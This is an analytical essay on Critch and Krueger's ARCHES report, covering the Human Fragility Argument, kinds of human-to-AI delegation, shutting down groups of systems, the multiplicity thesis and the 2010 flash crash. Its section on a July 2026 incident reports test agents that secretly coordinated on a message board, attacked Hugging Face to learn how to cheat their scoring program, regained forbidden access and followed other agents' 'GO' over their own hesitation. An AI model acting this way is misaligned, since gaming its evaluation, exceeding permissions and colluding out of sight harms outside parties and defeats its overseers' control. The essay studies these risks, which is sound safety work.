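Even a system with all three capabilities is unsurvivable only if it brings about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. A prepotent system that killed nearly everyone but left a population that could recover would still be survivable. So would one that made the air unbreathable but kept a few million people alive in sealed cities, at least for as long as it maintained the cities. Few people would call either system aligned, and Critch and Krueger accept that other discussions might set a different threshold for misalignment.

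The Human Fragility Argument is their reason for thinking that a prepotent system would probably be unsurvivable if nobody tried to make it safe. It has four steps:

1. Humans can survive only in very specific physical conditions.
2. A prepotent system would change the Earth on a global scale, and humans could not stop or reverse the change.
3. There are many kinds of change that would eventually violate at least one of the conditions humans need.
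4. Without any effort to keep the changes within survivable limits, they would probably go beyond them.

The conditions in step 1 include oxygen, liquid water, complex food that we can digest, and suitable temperature, pressure and radiation. Air and water must also be free of many poisons. Machines need much less, and they already work under the sea, in space and on Mars, where people can go only if other machines keep them alive. AI systems could therefore keep running in an environment that had become deadly to us. When human industry poisons its surroundings, it also harms the people who run it, which gives them a reason to stop.

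Step 2 follows from the definition of prepotence, but the definition specifies only how large the change must be. Humanity's own transformation of the Earth is exactly large enough, and there are now billions of us, so a change of that size is not always lethal. Critch and Krueger could reply that human activity has already shown the potential to destroy our species as a side effect, even though we can notice the damage and change course, and that an unstoppable process takes away that ability. Still, the argument works only if the changes continue or accumulate, as Critch and Krueger assume when they describe changes compounding over time. A system that made one enormous change and then stopped might leave the Earth habitable.

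### How the pathways add up

Critch and Krueger admit that any particular pathway to an unsurvivable Earth is unlikely. But they argue that at least one pathway is much more likely to occur, because human survival depends on so many conditions that could be violated.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty independent pathways, each with a 5% chance of occurring. The chance that none occurs is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that at least one occurs, and one would be enough to end human existence. The result is sensitive to the inputs, and would fall to 18% if each pathway had only a 1% chance.

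It also depends on the assumption that the pathways are independent, but careless developers might overlook the system's effects on both the air and the water. In one example, the developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, no pathway occurs, and if they are careless, each independently has a 10% chance of occurring. Each pathway still has an overall chance of 5%, but the chance that at least one occurs falls from 64% to 44%. If all twenty pathways occur together or not at all, that chance is 5%.

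This lowers the overall danger, but it doesn't weaken the Human Fragility Argument, which is about what happens when nobody makes an effort. In the example with careful and careless developers, the chance of extinction *given* careless developers is 88%. The shared cause concentrates the danger in the cases the argument is about. Calculating the total risk also requires an estimate of how often developers are careless, which the argument doesn't include.

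### Is a prepotent system like a random planet?

Step 4 is the most doubtful. Critch and Krueger support it by arguing that humans most likely could not survive an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system, just as an unprotected human would die very quickly on almost any planet picked at random.

But people design AI systems, train them on human writing and feedback, and discard versions that behave badly, so the resulting systems aren't a random sample of the possible ones. This is a common objection to counting arguments, which infer that an outcome is likely because most possibilities are of that kind. Most possible sequences of letters are nonsense, yet most books are readable because writers don't choose letters at random. Similarly, most possible future states of the Earth may be deadly, but we can infer little from this alone about which of them a real system would produce. A system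 would also start from an Earth that, unlike a random planet, is already habitable.

The comparison with planets cannot show that a commercially developed system would probably be lethal, even if the argument covers only systems that nobody has tried to make safe. Companies want systems that are useful and don't harm their customers, so the argument's scope depends on whether ordinary product development counts as trying to make a system safe. If it counts, the argument applies to almost no real system. If it doesn't, the argument applies to many real systems, but they have still gone through a selection process that a random planet has not.

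Selection by developers is not very reassuring, though. They can select only for what they observe, and a test before release would not show a system's effect on the atmosphere over several decades. They also cannot learn by trial and error from deploying a prepotent system, since nobody can reverse the deployment. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which a factory programmed to produce as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped it, even though he chose the program for a sensible purpose. To show that developers would make comparable mistakes with the air or the food supply, one would have to examine how they train and test their systems rather than count possible futures.

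The gap in the argument comes partly from the report's attempt to avoid assumptions about rational agents. Soares and Fallenstein could argue that a powerful agent would damage the human environment because it would want the resources. Critch and Krueger want their argument to cover systems that don't want anything, so they can't give that explanation and rely instead on the large number of deadly possibilities. Their argument covers more kinds of system, but it gives less reason to expect disaster from any one of them.

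Critch and Krueger anticipate much of this. They say that the danger depends on the distribution from which a prepotent system is drawn, which depends in turn on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. If the whole field worked on preserving human existence, perhaps humanity could give up control of the Earth and survive. They do not say whether less effort would be enough, a question they consider beyond the scope of their report. The meaning of "lethal by default" therefore depends on what one takes the default to be. The argument is fairly persuasive for a system built with no thought for human survival, but it leaves the risk from a system built with moderate care almost completely open.

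### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Critch and Krueger illustrate this uncertainty by contrasting two bodies of research on hazardous technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts affect one another in unforeseen ways and failures spread before anyone can contain them. If AI turned the whole world into such a system, Perrow's theory would predict catastrophic failures by default, even with competent people in charge.

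Research on high-reliability organisations is more encouraging, as it suggests that people can run some hazardous systems for decades without incident. Critch and Krueger ask whether prepotent AI could operate as safely as such an organisation, and do so indefinitely.

"Indefinitely" is a far harder standard than "for decades". An organisation with a 0.1% chance of a disastrous failure each year would have a 97% chance of getting through thirty years without one, and people would rightly consider it very reliable. But its chance of getting through a thousand years would be only 37%. The record of the best organisations therefore can't show that a prepotent system would be safe enough, unless the system's annual risk kept falling.

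Reliable organisations can also suspend operations after a near miss, and an outside authority can close them down if they become dangerous, but humans could not suspend or shut down a prepotent system. Perrow's theory is not decisive either, since an accident can be catastrophic for a power station or even a country without making the planet uninhabitable.

Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take such a risk when they could build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent. This is a good question for a developer who can choose between the two, but it doesn't help when a system becomes prepotent without anyone deciding that it should.

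### Extinction that humanity could have prevented

Humanity could die out on a planet that remains habitable. Critch and Krueger use "extinctive AI" for systems that would lead to extinction even though humanity could have prevented it at every point. They place this category between prepotent and unsurvivable AI.

For example, an unstoppable system could make life so comfortable and entertaining that people gradually lose interest in having children. Humanity could then die out without anyone wanting it to, even with clean air, plenty of food, and a system that never prevents anyone from starting a family. If each generation were half as large as the one before, a population of eight billion would disappear after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. For almost all of that time, people could save the species by having more children.

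The boundary with unsurvivable AI is blurry near the end of this story. Once the last people are too old to have children, nothing can save the species, so the system has become unsurvivable by Critch's test. But the physical environment is as healthy as ever, so the system fits the report's definition of unsurvivable AI only if the population's age counts as one of the "conditions" under which humans cannot survive.

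Critch and Krueger do not pursue this category because they suspect that prepotent AI is unsurvivable by default and that the cases in between may not matter much. That suspicion rests on the Human Fragility Argument, so it applies only where people have made no effort to keep the Earth habitable. If developers learned to protect the air, water and food supply, unsurvivable systems would become rarer, and extinctive ones would make up a larger share of the remaining danger. Preventing that kind of extinction would require people to notice what was happening and act on it, even if the systems kept the planet habitable.

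## Four kinds of delegation from humans to AI systems

How people delegate tasks to AI systems partly determines whether they can notice a slow decline and act on it. Critch and Krueger distinguish four kinds of delegation. They name each kind by the number of human stakeholders (those who delegate), followed by the number of AI systems.

- **Single/single:** one stakeholder delegates to one system. A traveller asks an assistant program to book a train ticket.
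- **Single/multi:** one stakeholder delegates to several systems. A farmer sends out a dozen driverless harvesters.
- **Multi/single:** several stakeholders delegate to one system. The residents of a block of flats share a program that controls the heating.
- **Multi/multi:** several stakeholders delegate to several systems. Thousands of commuters follow their own navigation apps on the same roads.

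The assistant may book the wrong ticket because it misinterprets what the traveller wants. The harvesters may each interpret the farmer's instructions correctly and still block one another at a gate. The heating program may have no setting that suits every resident, even with accurate information about what each one wants. On the roads, people want different things and their apps also interfere with one another.

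### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger write that successful delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of a situation involving the system, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed.

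ARCHES gives the example of a chief executive, Alice, who delegates work to an employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works and what he can do, and she has to explain her wishes in a way he will understand. Even if Bob sincerely wants to do what she intends, he may misread her instructions disastrously, so she also needs to be able to cancel his access to the building and the computers, or to fire him. Once she fires him, the other employees will usually stop going along with his plans, so her control over him depends partly on how the people around him behave. Control over an AI system that works among other AI systems likewise depends partly on how those other systems behave.

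The comparison is least reliable for comprehension. Alice can partly understand Bob by imagining herself in his place, but doing this with a machine can badly mislead people. Critch and Krueger describe an experiment by Su and colleagues (2017) with a program that classified small pictures correctly 86% of the time. By changing just one of the 1,024 pixels in an image, the researchers could make the program misclassify about 68% of the images. Someone who had watched the program at work would probably not have expected this. We have a much better idea of which mistakes to expect from people.

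The line between instruction and control can also look arbitrary, since pulling a machine's plug is arguably an instruction to stop. Critch and Krueger treat pulling the plug as control because it overrides any instructions the machine has received through the usual channels, such as its code or a keyboard. People who have this power must still decide when to use it. Critch and Krueger compare a system that defers to humans to a doctor who must respect a patient's refusal, even when she is sure the patient is wrong. But a system that ran a city's electricity could cause many deaths if it shut down because one person told it to.

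### What the four kinds classify

Critch and Krueger use the four kinds of delegation to classify delegation problems and research directions. They classify catastrophic risks separately, mainly by whether a single team was responsible for a dangerous technology and what that team knew and intended.

Suppose one company runs a fleet of AI systems. The systems might coordinate so badly that they produce dangerous amounts of waste, or so well that they can bargain with governments as a bloc. Both cases are single/multi delegation, but Critch and Krueger assign them to different types of risk because the company has overlooked a different danger in each. Either type can also arise from a single system with a single user.

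Of the twenty-nine research directions, twelve come under single/single delegation, eight under single/multi, five under multi/single and four under multi/multi. The emphasis on single/single seems odd, since the report criticises earlier work for concentrating on one human and one system. It arises partly because the report lists a direction relevant to several kinds of delegation only under the earliest of them. Methods for inspecting how a system reaches its decisions, for example, come under single/single delegation, though they would also help someone who runs many systems. More of the research therefore bears on larger groups than is listed under them. Even so, Critch and Krueger only describe the problems of one stakeholder controlling many systems, and propose no research direction specifically for that case.

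### Why "delegation" and not "alignment"

Critch and Krueger accept "alignment" as the name for existing research on one person and one system, where the term's meaning is fairly clear. The term is much less clear when several stakeholders want different things. With several systems, it is also ambiguous because "aligned" might mean that each system serves its own user or that the systems as a whole behave well.

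These two meanings can conflict. Imagine 1,000 commuters who can take either of two roads. The long road always takes 30 minutes. The short road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, so it takes 30 minutes if everyone uses it. If each app looks for the fastest route for its own driver, all the drivers end up on the short road and take 30 minutes. If the apps sent half the drivers each way, the short road would take 20 minutes and the average journey would fall to 25. But the apps would then be sending 500 drivers on a route ten minutes slower than the other one. The word "aligned" alone doesn't settle whether it describes the apps in the first case or the second.

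The term "delegation" avoids the question because it describes only who has handed a task to whom, but it supplies no standard of success. Critch and Krueger suggest that when there are many stakeholders, people may find it easier to agree on what counts as *mis*aligned, since nearly everyone would consider some outcomes worse than the present. An Earth on which humans cannot survive is the clearest example. That standard is useful for preventing extinction, but not for deciding which road the commuters should take.

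The term "delegation" also excludes people who are affected by a system but haven't delegated anything to it. For example, a pedestrian on the short road has an interest in what the apps do but isn't a stakeholder in Critch and Krueger's sense.

### When an institution counts as one stakeholder

A single stakeholder can be a person, but Critch and Krueger also count an institution as one if it is so well organised and so well aligned internally that an AI system could model it as a single human. They say it is still an open research question when an institution meets this condition.

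The ARCHES test for a single stakeholder refers to the perspective of an AI system, which is awkward because the report uses the language of delegation partly to avoid attributing perspectives to machines. The test could instead count an institution as a single stakeholder if its instructions are about as consistent as one person's would be. They need not be perfectly consistent, since individuals also change their minds.

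On this reading, whether an institution counts as one stakeholder or several depends on the task. A hospital would be one stakeholder for ordering bandages if its staff all agree on how a program should do it, but several for scheduling operations if surgeons and accountants give that program conflicting instructions. Being one stakeholder also requires organisation, because even if everyone in the hospital wants the same thing, a nurse who sees a program misbehaving may not know whom to tell.

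### When machines count as several systems

Critch and Krueger count systems by what they call operational separation. Each system must run on physically or virtually separate computing hardware. The sensors, processors and actuators (the parts that act on the world) within a system exchange a lot of information, while relatively little passes between systems.

Each of the farmer's dozen harvesters has a camera, a computer and a steering mechanism that constantly exchange data. The farmer has a dozen systems if the harvesters send one another only their positions every few seconds, but something closer to a single system if they send all their camera images to a computer in the barn that steers every wheel. There is no exact threshold, and a faster network could gradually turn several systems into one without changing what they do for the farmer.

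The test does not depend on where the machines came from or what they are for. Identical copies of a program count as several systems if they run separately, even if they all work towards the same goal. Critch and Krueger resist treating such a group as a single agent that has to be aligned with its owner, because this hides much of the difficulty, including how to divide up the work and how much freedom to give each unit. They also expect the problem to persist, because physical limits on communication make it almost certain that large computer systems will consist of partly separate units.

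The same machines can count as thousands of systems when the subject is delegation and as one system when the subject is prepotence, because prepotence depends on what all the copies jointly do to the Earth. The two counts are consistent as long as a writer makes clear which subject each one is for.

### One stakeholder with many systems

The farmer can't instruct each harvester as if it were the only one. Critch and Krueger describe this problem with a mathematical model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein and colleagues introduced in 2002.

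In this model, the world is in some state at each moment, and each unit observes only part of it. Each unit then chooses an action based only on what it has observed so far. The combined actions determine, partly by chance, the next state and a reward that all the units share. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the actions, not on how the world reached that state.) The problem is to find a set of rules π₁, …, πₙ, one for each unit, that maximises the expected total over time of the shared reward R(s, a₁, …, aₙ), where s is the state and aᵢ is unit i's action.

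Suppose two harvesters reach opposite sides of a gate that is wide enough for one, and neither can see the other. The best rule for a lone harvester is to drive through, but if both follow it, they always collide. If each flips a fair coin to decide whether to go or wait, exactly one goes half the time. If the farmer has given one of them priority in advance, they get through every time. But if the harvester with priority breaks down, the other will wait forever unless it receives a message.

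Critch and Krueger therefore want a theory of coordination that covers communications and norms as well as goals and beliefs. Norms here are rules that restrict what each unit does so that the whole group works well. People have such rules too, and we don't expect a person to do absolutely anything that seems to serve a good cause.

Developers can train all the units together and then let them act separately, or let them learn separately from the start. In the second case, each unit has to adapt to others that are also changing. Critch and Krueger think that coordination methods that let a human take part as one of the group may be considerably safer than ones designed only for machines. In 2020, they did not consider existing methods particularly suitable for this.

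One person also can't watch a thousand systems. A hierarchy would help, with some systems summarising the work of others, much as managers report to a chief executive. If each summary covers ten others, three layers of summaries are enough for a thousand systems. But the summaries have to describe what the systems did, and a system trained to write reports that people like may learn to write convincing excuses instead.

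The Dec-POMDP assumes that all the units share one reward, as when a farmer's machines bring in a single harvest. Single/multi delegation also includes cases where one person gives a thousand systems separate tasks, and the Dec-POMDP doesn't suit these. The systems may compete with one another or cooperate in ways their owner never intended.

### Shutting down a group

A person who can safely switch off any one of their machines may still be unable to switch them all off safely. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, where it is fairly safe for one doctor to stay home sick but would be dangerous for every doctor to do so on the same day. Each machine might hand over its work safely while the others are running, but stopping them all at once could cut off something people depend on.

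A shutdown that reaches only some of the systems can also be dangerous. A pilot can normally take off safely, but not if air traffic controllers around the world are on strike. Any procedure that stops the controllers from working should therefore ground the pilots too. The controllers should stop last, because planes already in the air need them until they land. If a shutdown command works on 99% of a group of 1,200 systems, twelve will keep running without the others that made their actions safe.

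It may not even be clear what shutting down a system means. Critch and Krueger ask how the term applies to a system that can send a copy of its program to another system before it stops. Computer networks offer some precedents, since engineers can already disconnect faulty machines and close down parts of a network gradually. But these methods seem to rely on components that follow fixed procedures, and AI systems may have learned their own ways of working together.

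### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent its own cybersecurity task and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat the program they believed would score their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

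METR conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, so their numbers are estimates.

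By the report's definitions, the test was single/multi delegation from the start, because one company delegated tasks to many separately running agents. But OpenAI designed it as if each agent would work alone. The agents turned their separate tasks into a joint project that nobody had assigned. They still count as several systems, because 70,000 messages among 1,200 agents is only about 60 each, far less information than each agent processes internally.

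One agent became an important coordinator. METR estimates that, while it was active, it sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, because the results might help the "collective". They also developed norms for sharing equipment, including signals to hold or veto an action, although they sometimes ignored one another's requests. A Dec-POMDP would describe this poorly, because the agents adopted a common goal themselves without OpenAI having given them a common reward.

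OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that recognised it should not harm Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if it had permission. Other agents refused to take part. Testing each agent alone might therefore not have revealed what it would do in the group. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

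It is less clear how much the agents gained by cooperating. METR thinks they reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but the agents did not find a general way to cheat the scoring program in the period METR studied. The check they were trying to evade was not part of OpenAI's version of the test.

The incident is better described as single/multi delegation with an externality, meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, than as multi/multi delegation. Hugging Face, the outside company that the agents harmed, had a stake in what happened in the everyday sense, but it was not a stakeholder in Critch and Krueger's sense, which is someone who delegates to AI. If victims counted as stakeholders, a driverless car with one owner would become a case of multi/single delegation as soon as it hit a pedestrian,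 and the classification would no longer show whose instructions a system has to reconcile. Because the label "single/multi" doesn't cover harm to outsiders, anyone who uses the scheme to assess a danger has to ask separately who else could be harmed.

A greater difficulty for the scheme is that the agents also delegated to one another, and it counts only humans as delegators. The label "single/multi" is correct in that OpenAI set the agents to work, but it omits that many of the instructions they followed came from other agents and that, according to OpenAI, no human directed the dangerous actions.

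OpenAI is also a doubtful example of a single stakeholder. There is no sign that its staff disagreed about the purpose of the test, but they did not share what they knew well enough. In late May, one team noticed the use of a message board and forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff who investigated an alert on 27 June linked it to the test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. When a more serious alert followed on 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response still did not know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was.

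OpenAI's efforts to stop the agents illustrate the problem of shutting down a group. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the shared service offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain high-level access to OpenAI's systems. The earlier agents therefore had an effect after their own work had ended, without copying themselves.

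OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. By 23 July, its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, they found another version still running and shut that down too.

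## Why delegation from one human to one system does not stay that way

The Hugging Face incident involved many agents because OpenAI had chosen to run many. Critch and Krueger argue that even a project with one stakeholder and one AI system is unlikely to stay that small once the system works well. Their multiplicity thesis starts from the moment when someone finds a way for one person to delegate effectively to one powerful system. Soon afterwards, other people will probably have an incentive to take a share of the control, and the creators or their rivals will probably have an incentive to produce more such systems. Critch and Krueger describe four pathways:

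- Outsiders see how much the system can do and try to own it or share control of it.
- The creators disagree about how to use it. They may never have settled the question while they were building it, because they weren't sure it would work.
- The creators duplicate the system and sell the copies.
- Other research groups see what the system can do and reproduce it.

The thesis as worded is hard to refute, because people can have an incentive without acting on it. It is more useful to ask whether the number of stakeholders and systems grows, and how quickly. The evidence since 2020 comes from systems much weaker than those Critch and Krueger had in mind, and these systems still make mistakes even when they serve a single user.

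### Outside claims and quarrels among the creators

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within a week Altman was back with a largely new board.

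The episode fits the thesis only loosely, because the board complained about Altman's candour, whereas Critch and Krueger expected creators to disagree over how to use a powerful system. It does show that a laboratory can stop acting as one stakeholder within days, and that an investor will step in when that happens. An earlier split had a more lasting effect. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a rival developer with its own AI systems.

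Governments have mostly asked for information. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the US government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain's AISI tests models but doesn't decide what companies do with them. A government or investor with this kind of influence is a stakeholder only if it also delegates something to the system. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, is a stakeholder because it builds OpenAI's models into its own products. If a government took over a laboratory outright, one stakeholder would replace another.

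### Copies and rivals

Developers did start selling their systems, though they mostly sell access rather than copies. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, two of the highest-scoring models of mid-2026, as available through an API. Customers use the API to send requests over the internet to a model running on computers the developer controls. Each customer delegates their own tasks, and many instances of the model run separately, so the result is multi/multi delegation. But the developer can still cut off any or all of its customers, which it couldn't do if it had sold them copies.

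Developers sometimes delay a model's public release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests the model was responsible but doesn't prove it.

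Project Glasswing is evidence against a strong reading of the thesis, since Anthropic chose not to sell the model to everyone at once. But the partners were outside organisations with their own software to protect, so restricting access kept the number of stakeholders low without reducing it to one.

Rivals usually match a new capability within months. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

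These figures exaggerate how fast rivals catch up, because a company can also overtake its own model. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro overtook its GPT-5 in October 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed both in November, more than three months after the release of GPT-5. Some of the margins are also tiny. GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro in December by 0.3 points, though each score was uncertain by several points. It is safer to conclude that several developers are close to the top at any time. A separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026) is consistent with this, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the three leading laboratories in September 2026.

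Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter more to the thesis because their developers can't take them back. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025, and four months behind on average in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares results on public and private tests and finds that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's estimate of four months would then become nearly eight. The newsletter Interconnects adds that such comparisons give every model the same simple setup, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

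Even eight months is not long, and a model months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If the lag in cybersecurity holds, a developer that withholds a new hacking capability gives defenders about half a year before anyone can download something similar.

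### If one developer gets far ahead

All of these figures come from a period when the leading developers progressed at roughly similar speeds. A developer that used AI to speed up its research might pull away from the others. Suppose it is four months ahead and begins to progress twice as fast as before, roughly the acceleration METR estimated for Anthropic. If its nearest rival never speeds up, after a year the lead will have grown to sixteen months of progress at the rival's pace. But if the rival also doubles its speed once it reaches the same level of ability, the lead stays at four calendar months, although each month now contains twice as much progress.

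A lead could also be larger than public rankings show, because a developer might keep its best models for its own use.

A decisive lead would prevent rivals from imitating the system, at least for a while, and might reduce the pressure to sell it. But the creators could still fall out and outsiders could still demand a share, and both groups would have more to fight over. The developer would probably also run many copies, as OpenAI did in its July test. So the most plausible alternative to multi/multi delegation is single/multi delegation. Research that considers only one system at a time would be incomplete under either.

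### Optimists and pessimists about coordination

If many stakeholders with many systems are likely, it matters whether researchers need to work out technical solutions for them in advance. On the optimistic view, there is no urgent need. People who already have powerful single/single systems could use treaties, standards and other non-technical means to avoid building prepotent AI, or to keep it safe if they did build it. (Some optimists add that the AI systems themselves would help people to coordinate, which is a separate argument.)

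Critch and Krueger's main historical example for this view is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to ban the production of CFCs. By their dating, governments reached this agreement only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. The protocol is good evidence that rival countries can give up a useful technology when the harm is global. However, 14 years is more than forty times the four months by which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, and CFCs, unlike AI systems, did not become more powerful during the negotiations.

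Their other example is the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community without a formal hierarchy that developed the internet's basic protocols by rough consensus. Participants had a strong reason to comply, since a computer that doesn't follow the protocols can't communicate with the others. But a company that ignores a costly safety standard may gain an advantage over those that follow it. The example is therefore a reason for optimism only about rules that benefit each person who follows them.

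On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to use powerful systems safely together unless researchers had prepared technical solutions for multi/multi delegation. Critch and Krueger cite the First World War, in which armies had machine guns and mustard gas but lacked tactics suited to them, and soldiers died in unprecedented numbers. The war shows that leaders can fail to adapt to technology even when it has developed over decades. It is weaker evidence about how well people coordinate, because the armies were trying to defeat one another.

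Critch and Krueger also imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can suddenly think a thousand times faster. They could each do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Science, diplomacy and research on delegation might advance enormously. But if the fastest-growing industries were also the most polluting, they could ruin the environment before anyone reacted, and the upheaval might tempt many groups to seize power. Critch and Krueger suggest that the spread of powerful single/single AI could be destabilising in a similar way. The thought experiment illustrates the danger, but it gives no reason to think that the bad outcome is more likely than the good one.

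### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The pessimists' best example is a real failure among many automated systems. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studies trading records for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It also quotes at length from the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and securities.

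At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on its shares. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts.

Few people wanted to buy that many contracts. In those 13 minutes, investors who were building up or reducing long-term positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, according to passages from the official account in Mother Jones (2010). High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly, usually buy some of the excess, but they hold it only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 busiest of these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. A larger group of slower intermediaries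 never held more than 1,500.

The high-frequency traders soon began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' finding that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised trading volume without adding buyers. The mutual fund's program set its pace by volume, so it was designed to sell faster as volume rose.

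The E-mini's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its earlier level.

Some shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

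The high-frequency traders behaved much as usual during the crash, and this is the finding that matters most for multi/multi delegation. Kirilenko and colleagues compared, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with the price. While the price was falling, the pattern was not significantly different from that of the previous three days. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but did contribute to it. Someone who had examined one of the traders' programs on an ordinary day would have had little warning that it could contribute to a crash.

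But the crash is also an argument for better single/single delegation. The mutual fund's program followed its owner's instructions, which were poor. If it had slowed its selling as the price fell, the crash might have been milder or not happened at all. The causes remained in dispute. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the futures regulator, said that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe as well as the large sale. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account did not convince everyone in the business.

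Optimists can point to how quickly regulators responded. That same month, the head of the SEC described new limits on how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. The repair didn't end such events, though. Prices in the market for US government debt lurched in a similar way in October 2014, and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that these episodes may be a feature of the "new normal". Regulators had a chance to make repairs only because the damage was reversible.

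### Preparing without knowing who is right

Critch and Krueger argue that it is wise to think in technical detail about problems involving many stakeholders and many AI systems before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. They call this value judgement multi/multi preparedness. They do not side with either the optimists or the pessimists, but they say pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what it predicts.

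The five-second pause is a good example of such preparation. The exchange designed it before the crash to stop one forced sale from setting off another, and did not need to know which program would cause the trouble. But its designers knew a great deal about how a futures market works. Researchers preparing for future AI systems know much less about what those systems will be like, so some of their solutions may prove useless.

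The precautionary view also leaves open how much to prepare. Someone who spends a year on multi/multi delegation can't spend it making a single system reliable, which might be the better use of the time if powerful single systems are still far from doing what one person wants. But rivals and open-weight models have caught up quickly, so there may be only months between the first success and its spread, which is a reason to do some of the multi/multi work now.

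### Research benefits and deployment benefits

Critch and Krueger still want researchers to work on single/single delegation, which they regard as the first and simplest problem. They think people who can't solve it are very unlikely to manage many interacting systems. They also expect single/single research to help with single/multi and multi/single delegation, and work on those to help with multi/multi delegation. Within the single/single, single/multi and multi/single categories, they expect better comprehension to help with instruction, and both to help with control.

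These are research benefits. Critch and Krueger distinguish them from deployment benefits, which come from putting the results to use, because an advance can help later research and still do harm when companies deploy it. The harm could come about in five steps:

1. Researchers find a method that makes an AI system serve one person reliably.
2. The system becomes more useful and appears safe, so companies release it sooner or to more people.
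3. Many stakeholders now have systems of their own, and these systems affect one another.
4. The developers designed and tested the system for one user, so they have not accounted for these effects.
5. Errors follow, and they are dangerous if the systems have enough impact as a group.

Imagine AI assistants that move their owners' savings at the first sign of trouble at a bank. The bank can pay out 10% of its deposits immediately and raise cash for another 5% each day. At first, the assistants are so unreliable that most people check their advice and move the money themselves. After a worrying rumour, customers withdraw 30% of the deposits over ten days, and the bank copes. Then researchers make the assistants trustworthy, and people let them act alone. After the next rumour, the same 30% leaves within a minute and the bank fails, even though every assistant has done what its owner wanted.

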